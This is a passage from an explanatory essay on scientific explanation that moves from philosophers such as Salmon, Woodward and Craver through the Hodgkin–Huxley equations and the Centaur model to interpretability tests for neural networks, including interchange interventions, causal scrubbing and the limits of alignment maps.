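where θ is the sun's angle above the horizon. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and this derivation explains the shadow's length. But we can rearrange the formula as h = s tan θ and derive the height of the pole from its shadow. The premises are true, the law is the same and the logic is just as good, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres high. For that we would have to ask whoever put it up.

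The philosopher Wesley Salmon used the example of John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills, to show a different fault. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so we can derive that Jones won't, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Salmon remarked that irrelevant premises are harmless in arguments "but fatal in explanations". The arithmetic added to the truth theory for German is irrelevant in the same way.

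Salmon first tried to exclude irrelevant factors by counting a factor as explanatory only if it changed the probability of the outcome, which the pills don't do for men. But two different causal structures can produce exactly the same probabilities, just as two different programs can produce exactly the same outputs. For example, air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the weather. If the reading instead affected the air pressure, which then affected the weather, the three could be correlated in exactly the same way.

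### What would happen if we changed something

We can tell the two stories about the barometer apart by moving its needle, which doesn't change the weather. James Woodward bases his theory of explanation on this kind of test. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson (2021) summarizes the theory as saying that we explain something by showing what it depends on, so that we can say how it would differ if we intervened. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow. Shining a lamp on the end of the shadow also shortens it, but doesn't change the height of the pole. Jones won't become pregnant even if he stops taking his pills.

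Explanations can meet this requirement to different degrees. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, points out that we can answer some questions about what would have happened even with a model that only summarizes behaviour, and that we can answer more with deeper explanations. Someone who knows that a program returns the sum from 1 to n can work out what it would have returned for 101 instead of 100. To work out what it would return after a fault in one step, they need to know which steps it takes. Even with the table of stored answers, we can look up what the output would have been for any other number in the table, so Woodward's requirement doesn't rule it out entirely. The requirement still gives us a reason to rank the table last, because the table doesn't show why its entries follow a pattern or when that pattern would break down.

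Craver argues that the difference between explaining and predicting matters because explanations are more useful for controlling things. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut, which kept the peanut away from the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, those three went on choosing the far end. Craver takes this as a sign that they had learned a rule and didn't understand the tube. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, since the far end still worked and they had no reason to change. But the rule does illustrate his point, because it leaves out the trap, and so nobody could learn from it that turning the tube over makes a difference.

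### Matching the parts of a mechanism

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, add that a model explains a brain process only if it maps plausibly onto the mechanism responsible. According to Thompson, this means that the model's variables must correspond to identifiable components or features of the mechanism, and the causal relations between the variables must correspond to what the components do to one another. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, applies the same standard to models that describe the brain as computing something.

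Craver's examples of models that fail are mostly famous successes at prediction. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles gives the positions of the planets, but nothing in the sky corresponds to the circles. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen emits, in nanometres:

λ = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4)

Johann Balmer's nineteenth-century formula gives the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible spectral lines in terms of a whole number, n. Setting n to 3, for example, gives 656.2 nanometres, the wavelength of the red line. Balmer's n had no physical meaning until Niels Bohr's model of the atom identified it with the energy level an electron drops from. The formula's predictions stayed the same, but n now stood for something in the atom.

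Some models describe a mechanism that could produce the behaviour but doesn't. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will multiply numbers correctly, although most people don't multiply that way. Craver calls these how-possibly models, in contrast to how-actually models, which describe the parts that actually produce the behaviour. The loop is a how-possibly model of the formula program. Craver also warns that words such as "encode" and "process" can make a gap in an account look like part of the mechanism.

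He doesn't demand every detail, because a complete description of a mechanism would be useless to people, who can keep track of only a few interactions at once. He also accepts that the question we ask determines which details are relevant. This makes the requirement more reasonable but harder to apply, because two researchers with different questions may disagree about whether a model has left out something that matters. Researchers have disagreed in this way about one of the most successful models in biology.

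### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

Nerve cells send signals as action potentials, which are brief spikes in the voltage across their outer membrane. At rest, the inside of the cell is 60 to 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. If a stimulus pushes the voltage past a threshold, sodium ions flow in and the voltage climbs to about +35 millivolts. Then potassium ions flow out and the voltage drops again. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied this process in a giant nerve fibre of the squid and found that the membrane's conductance, or how easily it lets each kind of ion through, depends on the voltage. The flow of ions also changes the voltage, so conductance and voltage affect each other.

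In 1952 they published equations for the current across the membrane. The total is the sum of a current that charges the membrane, a small leak, and two main currents:

potassium current = P × n⁴ × (V − V₁)

sodium current = S × m³h × (V − V₂)

P and S are the highest conductances the membrane can reach for each ion. V is the voltage, and V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at which potassium and sodium would stop flowing. The terms n, m and h vary between 0 and 1, and each changes at a rate that depends on the voltage. For n the rule is

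dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where the voltage determines α and β. Because the equation raises n to the fourth power, a moderate change in n has a large effect. When n goes from 0.3 to 0.8, the potassium conductance goes from under 1% of its maximum to 41%.

Hodgkin and Huxley suggested a physical interpretation of these terms. Potassium might cross the membrane only where four particles are in position at once. If each is in position with probability n, all four are with probability n⁴. Sodium might need three particles in position and no fourth particle blocking the way, which would give m³h. But Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen the expressions because they fitted the measurements and kept the calculations simple. From the equations they could derive the spike's shape, height, threshold and speed, and much else.

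In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* (2008), Craver denies that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations explain the action potential, though he calls them an apparent dream case for the view that explaining is deriving from laws, since they combine laws of physics with facts about the cell. His main evidence is Hodgkin and Huxley's own warning that the equations' success was no evidence for the particles they had hypothesised, and that equations "of very different form" would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well. Craver also quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who observed that lookup tables could have replaced the expressions for the conductances. The resulting model would produce the same spikes without describing how ions cross the membrane.

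Over the following decades, researchers found out how ions cross the membrane. According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, Hodgkin and Huxley never mention ion channels, the pores through which sodium and potassium pass, in their papers. Craver reports that from 1965 to 1973, prominent scientists at the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society asked anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it implied nothing about mechanism. Biochemists later isolated the channels and showed that they are proteins that change shape as the voltage changes. Hodgkin and Huxley turned out to be partly right about the particles. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, notes that the potassium channel does have four subunits that change shape when it opens. But the subunits don't cross from one side of the membrane to the other, which is how Hodgkin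 and Huxley had imagined the particles moving.

Levy thinks Craver has misread what the equations were for. Immediately after their warning, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that simple changes in permeability were "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of the phenomena. Levy argues that they deliberately left out the molecules in order to explain how a very large number of small events adds up to the behaviour of the whole cell. A description of each channel's structure wouldn't make that clearer.

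*Potential Controversies* (2017) defends the equations by Woodward's standard. The equations imply, for example, that an experimenter can alter the sodium current without altering the potassium current, and that separate processes open and shut the sodium pathway. In 1973, Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas used enzymes inside the cell to remove the shutting process alone. Their results also counted against the equations on one point, because the shutting process didn't depend on voltage in the way h implies. That is good evidence against treating h as a mere fitting device, since an experiment on the cell can show that a term is wrong only if the term is a claim about the cell.

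The dispute is easier to settle if we ask what each side wants explained. The voltage rises and then falls because sodium flows in and then potassium flows out. The equations explain this because they contain variables for both currents, which experimenters could measure and change separately. They don't explain why the membrane lets more sodium through when the voltage rises. Nobody knew why in 1952, and fitting a curve to the change doesn't provide a reason. The same equations can therefore explain one thing and merely describe another. We miss this if we ask whether a model is explanatory as a whole, and the same is true of models of the mind.

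### Explaining without the mechanism

Frances Egan defends explanations that leave out how a system's parts work. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan (2017) describes a common method in cognitive neuroscience. The theorist proposes that a system computes a certain mathematical function, then shows why computing it amounts to exercising the ability being explained, given the system's normal surroundings. In one of her examples, a theory of reaching, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If the hand is at (10, 20) and a cup is at (35, 30), the difference is (25, 10), which is the movement the hand has to make.

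The second step explains why reaching movements get the hand to the cup, which a record of those movements wouldn't do. The theory also covers abnormal surroundings. If someone wears glasses that make everything appear ten centimetres to the left, the same subtraction should send the hand ten centimetres to the left of the cup, at least until the person adjusts. Another of Egan's examples is Shimon Ullman's theory that vision recovers an object's shape from three views of four points on it. The computation finds the one rigid shape that fits the views, which explains why vision succeeds in a world where most objects keep their shape. We should expect it to go wrong if the points move relative to one another.

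Like Marr's top level, Egan's explanations don't distinguish the loop from the formula. Craver would therefore say that they leave out what explains the ability. But if we want to know why the hand reaches the cup, a list of the brain regions involved may not help unless we also learn that together they compute the right difference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that accounts of cognitive mechanisms often list the computational tasks between stimulus and response without describing how parts of the brain perform them.

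*Minimal models* leave out even the tasks. Thompson explains them using Robert Batterman and Collin Rice's distinction between asking why one system behaves as it does and asking why many different systems behave the same way. For instance, neurons with very different chemistry can show the same relation between the current they receive and the rate at which they fire. Lauren Ross discusses a mathematical result for transforming the equations for all neurons in one such class into a single simple model. The transformation explains why the neurons behave alike by showing that the differences in their chemistry don't affect the pattern. A detailed mechanism for each neuron would explain that neuron's behaviour, but not what the neurons have in common.

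A third kind of explanation appeals to efficiency. Suppose a cell in the eye can signal only ten distinguishable levels of brightness, and most of what the animal sees is moderately bright. If the cell spread its levels evenly from darkness to full sunlight, it would rarely use most of them. It can convey more information by devoting most of its levels to the middle of the range. This explains why the cell responds as it does, and it predicts a different response in an animal that lives somewhere darker. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that such explanations aren't causal, and her paper *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) uses computational work of this sort to challenge Kaplan's claim that models explain by describing mechanisms.

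Efficiency explanations often lack the evidence they need. A response can be efficient by accident, so we have to show that evolution or learning favoured it because it was efficient. For a minimal model, we have to show that the omitted details make no difference, which takes a mathematical argument or many experiments. With that evidence, an efficiency explanation tells us why a system behaves one way and not another, and a minimal model tells us why systems with different internal workings behave alike. A record of behaviour can't tell us either of these things, but neither kind of explanation would tell us how to repair a particular broken cell.

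### Centaur and the psychology experiments

These requirements offer a way to assess Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in 2025 as a general model of human behaviour. They built it by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a set of written transcripts from 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices in tasks such as gambles and memory tests. Centaur learned to predict each choice from the instructions and what the person had done so far.

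Binz and colleagues tested their model on people whose data they had held back. It predicted their choices better than the original Llama did, and in almost every experiment it also beat the models psychologists had designed for that kind of task. It did well when the researchers gave a familiar task a new cover story or changed the task's structure. After the extra training, the model's internal states also predicted recordings of human brain activity better.

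Scientists often say a model like this "explains" much of the variation in the data. Thompson warns that the word has a different meaning there. In statistics, explaining variance means predicting it, and a model can do that without showing why the data vary. A perfect copy of a person would predict that person's choices perfectly, but we would understand the copy no better than we understand the person.

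Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur isn't a theory of cognition and doesn't always behave like a person. When they tested its short-term memory, it could recall as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. More training data might correct this mismatch, but a model that matched the human limit because it was trained on human data would still not explain why people have that limit. A psychologist's model with a limited memory store at least offers a possible reason, even if it is wrong.

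Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, set out what would make a foundation model explanatory. They give some credit for breadth, as with Centaur, because a model that fits many related experiments is less likely to fit them all by luck. But a high average score can hide failure on the comparison an experiment was designed to make. If two theories of choice agree on 95 out of 100 gambles, a model could predict those 95 perfectly, get the other five wrong, and still have an excellent score. Shah and colleagues also want researchers to compare models that differ in one respect, such as their design or training, to find out which features a model needs to reproduce the human pattern.

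By Woodward's standard, Centaur explains a little, because we can change the wording or the rewards in an experiment and use it to predict what people would do. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, it doesn't yet explain how people choose, because nobody has shown that its components correspond to parts or activities of the mind. The brain recordings don't establish this, since one set of numbers can predict another even if the two systems work differently. Centaur also doesn't meet Egan's standard by itself, because its weights don't specify what function people compute or why that function is useful to them.

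Beisbart (2025) argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that to understand why something happens, people need to have an explanation, accept it with good reason and be able to draw conclusions from it. The weights of a network that predicts the weather might contain an explanation, but if scientists don't know that they do, they can't do any of this. He allows that scientists can still learn from the network in an investigation of their own, and Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple model of a decision strategy missed, and revised the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The revised model describes a strategy that people might be following, and psychologists can test it.

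### Explaining a neural network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the philosophers' distinctions to neural networks in their definition of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks work internally. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions.

First, the explanation must be *model-level*, which means it concerns the network and not the larger product built around it. A chatbot may also use search tools or call several networks, so an explanation of its overall behaviour falls outside the definition. Second, the explanation must be *ontic*, which means it refers to things that really exist in the network. A fiction that helps people predict outputs doesn't qualify. Third, the explanation must be *causal-mechanistic*, following the process from input to output step by step, without gaps. This excludes correlations, general laws and appeals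 to purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. Finally, the explanation must be *falsifiable*, so that some possible result would count against it.

The second and third conditions resemble Craver's mapping requirement. The particles behind n, m and h would have failed them in 1952, and Claude's account of carrying the 1 fails them too. The definition also excludes Egan's explanations and explanations that appeal to efficiency. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they don't mean that other kinds of interpretability are useless, so the definition is best read as marking out a field of research, not as a test for explanation in general. Even within that field, it is hard to give an explanation with no gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also let the required precision depend on what the explanation is for. But once we allow rough explanations, we have to decide which gaps are acceptable, as Craver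 does.

Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to set the study of mechanisms against the study of behaviour. A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, so researchers have to describe the behaviour carefully before they can look for what produces it. Craver makes the same point about nerve cells. A full description of the action potential includes the conditions that prevent it, such as a poison that blocks sodium, and how it changes in a wider nerve fibre. Each such fact rules out some mechanisms that would fit the ordinary spike. For a language model, Williams and colleagues recommend studying unusual inputs and patterns of breakdown, which Marr also thought could help identify an algorithm. Researchers also usually judge experiments on a network's insides by its behaviour, altering a component and seeing how the output changes.

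Williams and colleagues also question the search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activations down into features, and some settings produce more and finer features than others. A feature for one topic may split into several for its subtopics. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where we can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one mechanism and also explain that step by the opening and closing of ion channels, without either description being the only true one.

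The comparison works well when features split neatly, because the finer description then fits inside the coarser one. It is less reassuring when two descriptions overlap only partly or attribute different steps to the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a unique underlying explanation for researchers to find. If they are right, at most one of two conflicting accounts can be correct, and researchers need experiments that could show which, if either, is.

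## Testing an account by changing internal states

If two accounts of a neural network differ on what an internal state stands for, they usually also differ on what the network will do when that state changes. Researchers can therefore test the accounts by changing the state and observing what the network does. These tests provide the kind of causal evidence that Evans wanted about speakers, and they apply Woodward's standard for explanations to the network's internal states as well as its inputs.

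The theory behind the test is *causal abstraction*. It treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as sets of variables that affect one another. An *alignment map* specifies which states of the network correspond to which variables of the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a state always has the effect that the algorithm predicts for the corresponding variable. In symbols,

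τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

where τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. We should get the same result whether we change the network and translate what happens, or translate the change and run the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't tell us where the network represents each variable. Stricter definitions therefore assign each variable its own part of the network.

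### Two accounts of one sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates the test with a network that takes three digits, x, y and z, and returns their sum. On one account, a group of units halfway through the network stores x + y, and the later layers add z. On a rival account, the same units store y + z, and the later layers add x. Both accounts give the right sum for every input.

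To test whether these units store x + y or y + z, the researchers run the network on a *source input*, (4, 5, 7), and record the units' state. They then run it on a *base input*, (1, 2, 3), but replace the units' state with the recorded one. This is an *interchange intervention*. If the units store x + y, they now hold 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the 3 from the base input and returns 12. If they store y + z, they hold 5 + 7 = 12, and the network adds the 1 from the base input and returns 13.

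| What the units store | Value from the source | Added from the base | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| x + z | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| y | 5 | 1 + 3 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 16 | nothing | 16 |
| nothing that the network uses | – | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |

An output of 13 would fit two of these accounts, so one swap may not be enough to tell them apart. The choice of inputs also matters. Geiger and colleagues use (4, 5, 6) as the source, and with that input the x + y account and the y + z account both predict 12. The two accounts agree whenever x and z change by the same amount from base to source. With digits from 0 to 9, this happens in 67,000 of the million possible pairs of base and source.

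### Scoring the match

A full test has four steps:

1. Choose an algorithm and list its intermediate variables.
2. Fit an alignment map, which says where and how the network stores each variable.
3. Choose many pairs of inputs, and make the same swap in the network and in the algorithm for each pair.
4. Calculate how often the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The result of the last step is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If the units in the example store x + y, the x + y account scores 100% over all million pairs and the y + z account scores 6.7%. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score is the network's ordinary accuracy, so the test includes a check on behaviour as a special case.

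A network can have perfect accuracy and still get less than 100% on this score. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that computes "and", returning true only when both its inputs are true. It is right on all four combinations of inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each input, so there are 32 possible swaps, and the network matches the algorithm on 26 of them, or 81.25%. Further training on the swaps raised the score to 100% without changing any of the network's four answers.

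Swapping states is also more informative than reading them. Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to work out a variable such as x + y from a network's activations. But a probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information, and Geiger and colleagues construct a network where this happens. A swap that changes the output shows that the state affects what the network does.

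In larger networks the match is usually partial. Geiger and colleagues trained two language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". One, based on BERT, got 88% of the hardest test questions right, and the other got 46%. They then swapped internal states and found that the BERT model roughly followed an algorithm from logic that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. They found no such structure in the weaker model.

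### Training the map

A network may spread one variable over many units, and one unit may help to store several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can mislead a test, using another network that computes "and". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false. Two hidden units compute, to two decimal places,

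h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and the network returns true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose we propose that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. We take h₁ from the source (1, 1) and put it into a run on the base (0, 1). The algorithm now has two true values, so it predicts true. But h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, and the network returns false.

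The algorithm is right, but the assumed mapping between its variables and the hidden units is wrong. The hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so if we rotate the state back, its coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. We can then replace the first coordinate and rotate the result forward again. The two units' values now add up to 1.88, and the network returns true, as predicted.

Nobody could guess the right rotation for a layer with thousands of units, so Geiger and colleagues find it by training, using a method they call *distributed alignment search*. The computer starts with an arbitrary rotation, makes a swap in the rotated coordinates, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this over many pairs of inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers calculate the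 score on pairs that the training didn't use.

One network in the study takes two pairs of objects and should output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. Psychologists use this task to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With a trained rotation, it scored 100%.

Another perfect score came from a language model that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The algorithm has a variable for whether the first word entails the second, and the researchers found a state that matched it on every swap. But they could split this state into two parts, one for each word. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the model could pass the test even if the state stored only the two words and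 not yet the result of comparing them. In the network that compared pairs of objects, the states for "these two match" didn't split in this way.

### Removing states and scrubbing them

*Ablation* is a simpler test in which researchers remove a state, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, and see whether the network can still do its task. Removing one part shows whether the network needs it, and removing everything outside a circuit shows whether the circuit is enough. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *INTERPBENCH* that different ways of removing a state give different results. Ablation also can't easily separate the two accounts of the sum, since both imply that the network will get its sums wrong without the units in the middle.

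In *causal scrubbing*, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, researchers test an account by changing what it treats as irrelevant. If the middle units store only x + y, replacing their state for (1, 2, 3) with their state for (3, 0, 8) should still make the network return 6, because x + y is 3 in both cases. If the units actually store y + z, the network will return 1 + 8 = 9. Researchers also replace every state that the account leaves out with one from a random input, and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

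*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats this kind of replacement as the same operation as an interchange intervention. In the earlier test, the account had to predict a particular new answer, whereas here it predicts that the answer will stay the same. Causal scrubbing is therefore good at detecting accounts that omit something the network uses, but much worse at detecting accounts that include too much. An account that treats every detail of the input as relevant allows no replacements, so it passes automatically.

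### Networks with a known algorithm

To test these methods, researchers need networks whose algorithm they already know. A tool called Tracr makes them by translating a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. But most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on these networks may not work on ordinary ones.

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to follow such programs. During training, they made the same swap in the program and in the network, and penalized the network if the outputs differed. This method has a loophole, because it never tests the parts of the network that don't correspond to anything in the program. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and one part does so while a second part adds x and a third subtracts it. The network's output matches the program's for every input, and still matches after any swap of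 the first part. But if the input is 1 and we put the second part in the state it has when the input is 4, the network returns 8 when it should return 5.

To close the loophole, the researchers also swapped the parts with no counterpart in the program and penalized any change in the output. Without this step, some parts that should have been idle had large effects. The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a circuit that other researchers had proposed for a language model. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

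Gupta and colleagues used these networks to compare five methods of finding circuits automatically. One, ACDC, clearly outperformed a rival method, node subnetwork probing, although an earlier comparison on ordinary networks had been much less clear. The collection is less useful for judging interchange interventions themselves. We know what these networks compute largely because they scored 100% on swaps, so they can't provide independent evidence that swaps reveal the true algorithm. The networks are also small, and each performs only one task.

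### Requiring every part to match

Researchers usually score swaps by the network's final output, so errors in different parts of an account can cancel out, as the second and third parts of the 3x + 2 network do. Gauderis and colleagues propose a stricter standard as part of what they call *compositional interpretability*. They want an account to explain each part of a network and how the parts fit together, so that the explanations combine into an account of the whole.

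Their test is whether someone could rebuild each part from its explanation. For every part that the account covers, they require

distance(what the part does, what the rebuilt part does) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest error that the researcher will accept. An explanation such as "this part computes a mathematical function" is true but fails, because nobody could rebuild the part from it. An account of the 3x + 2 network that called its second and third parts idle would also fail, although it predicts every output. The researcher chooses the inputs for the comparison. If they include only ordinary inputs, the test shows that the account fits what the part normally does. To show that the account also gets causes and effects right, they have to include altered states.

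If every part matches exactly, the whole must match too. If small errors are allowed, the whole may not match, because later parts can magnify an early error. If one part is off by 0.01 and the next multiplies its input by 1,000, the result is off by 10. The standard also depends on how researchers divide up the network. Gauderis and colleagues want to reorganize networks into simpler parts before explaining them, without changing the function they compute. That requires care, because rewriting the loop program as the formula would also preserve its function, but an account of the formula's steps would be wrong about the loop.

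### When any algorithm fits

The map causes a more basic problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any reversible map, they can align almost any network with any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- It must be possible to number the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- Each layer must give every input a different state.
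- In each layer, every possible output must have some state that leads to it.
- The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network must already solve the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for real language models.

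The sum network shows how the proof works. Suppose its middle layer stores y + z, but we want a map under which it appears to store x + y. Every input has its own state in this layer, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from the state. It relabels the state for (1, 2, 3) as "3, from input (1, 2, 3)" and the state for (4, 5, 7) as "9, from input (4, 5, 7)". Swapping the 9 into the first run gives the label "9, from input (1, 2, 3)". No real input produces that label, so the map can assign it to any unused state, and we choose one that makes the network return the algorithm's answer, 9 + 3 = 12. The map does this for every possible swap, so it acts as a table of the algorithm's answers, which the network only has to output.

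The fifth assumption makes this result especially important to whether matching behaviour is enough. Any algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network will pass the test of internal states, provided it fits inside the network. So if there are no limits on the map, this test adds almost nothing to a test of outputs.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, using small neural networks as the maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. With a powerful map, this algorithm scored close to 100% on models with random weights, which hadn't learned any language. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps,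 but the algorithm's score on that model was nearly perfect from the start.

The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, since they can't do the task. A researcher can easily exclude them just by checking the network's answers without any swaps. But they show that ordinary training can produce a misleading map, and that a high score may reflect what the map has learned. Such a map is like the code book in Millhouse's example of the dripping tap.

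The maps didn't always succeed. In the task with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and works out the answer in one later step. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, probably because even their most powerful map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it is easy to find.

### Which limits restore the test

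The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which can't store a separate answer for each input. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and their scores are more informative. In the task with Juana and Kristi, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. In the task with two pairs of objects, with linear maps, the results of the two comparisons were much harder to access in the network's third layer than in its first. With non-linear maps this difference disappeared, and the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly.

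Geiger and colleagues also suggest a reason to expect linear maps to find what a network uses: if a linear map can extract a piece of information, later parts of the network can probably read it easily too. But some networks store information in other ways. In one experiment, small networks trained to repeat sequences stored the position of each symbol in the size of their activations. A linear map would miss this, and a researcher might wrongly reject the correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in the map.

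Linear maps can also make a wrong account pass. Suppose that one unit of a sum network stores x + y, but nothing later in the network uses it, while another unit computes the total directly. For (1, 2, 3) these units hold 3 and 6, and for (4, 5, 7) they hold 9 and 16. A linear map that keeps the first number and subtracts it from the second turns these pairs into (3, 3) and (9, 7). Replacing the first number of the first pair with 9 gives (9, 3). Reversing the map turns this into (9, 12), so the network returns 12, the sum of 9 and z = 3. The account on which the network adds z to a stored x + y will pass every such swap, although the network never uses the stored value.

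In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this kind of error in real language models. They proved that a linear map can connect a state that only distinguishes two groups of inputs to an unrelated state that controls the output, and that even a rotation can do so under stricter conditions. They demonstrated this with a rule that no competent model follows, in which a sentence about a man takes "is" and a sentence about a woman takes "are". With a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, swapping the subject's gender still changed the verb.

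When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1, and researchers had suggested that Meta's model Llama 3.1 might have a variable for this. If it does, replacing the variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should make the model answer 81 instead of 91. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the more flexible map found one that passed this test well. Yet removing the two dimensions that the map used (ablation) lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. Ablation can therefore catch errors that swaps miss, though not with certainty, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model might also represent the carried 1 somewhere else, in a form the map couldn't reach.

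Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. If the map had captured how the model keeps track of names in general, it should have worked for new ones.

Geiger and colleagues use this idea to answer the theorem. They accept that in a minimal sense a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, because we can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains much. They think a good explanation should also help us predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to help. They cite research from 2025 in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle unfamiliar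 versions of a task. For example, a model might be able to tell whether a price in dollars lies between two others. If it represents the comparison in a general way, and prices in Turkish lira reach the same internal variable, we can expect it to answer correctly in lira before we test it.

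## Whether the tests single out one account

Limits on the alignment map stop some wrong accounts from passing, but more than one account may still pass. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and assumptions determine a single value for it. Suppose we can observe only that two numbers sum to 10. We can't identify the numbers, because 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6, and observing the sum again doesn't help. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of a neural network identify a single account of it. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list every possible circuit.

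They counted two accounts as rivals only if both explained the same behaviour in the same kind of terms. They therefore didn't count a description of what a network computes as a rival to a description of how it does so. They did count two accounts that place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Every account of one XOR network

In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether A is true without B, or B without A.

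Researchers usually look for an account in one of two ways. They may start with the network, find a circuit that does the task, and then work out what its units compute. Or they may start with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out, usually with interchange interventions.

Méloux and colleagues tried the circuit-first order by running every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. This step checks only outputs, so it tests the behavioural faithfulness of parts of a network. They then tried to label each unit in these circuits with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". For each unit, they chose a cut-off and treated activations above it as true and those below it as false. Each gate had to give the right value when applied to the values before it. The average circuit had about 536 sets of labels that worked,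 which makes 45,543 accounts in total. The paper's main figure gives a much smaller number, 25 "unique abstractions", which they don't explain in the text.

A second XOR network shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. In one of its circuits, two units in the first layer respond to the inputs in the same order:

| True inputs | Unit's activation | With a low cut-off | With a high cut-off |
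|---|---|---|---|
| neither | highest | true | true |
| one | in between | true | false |
| both | lowest | false | false |
| Resulting label | | "not both" | "neither" |

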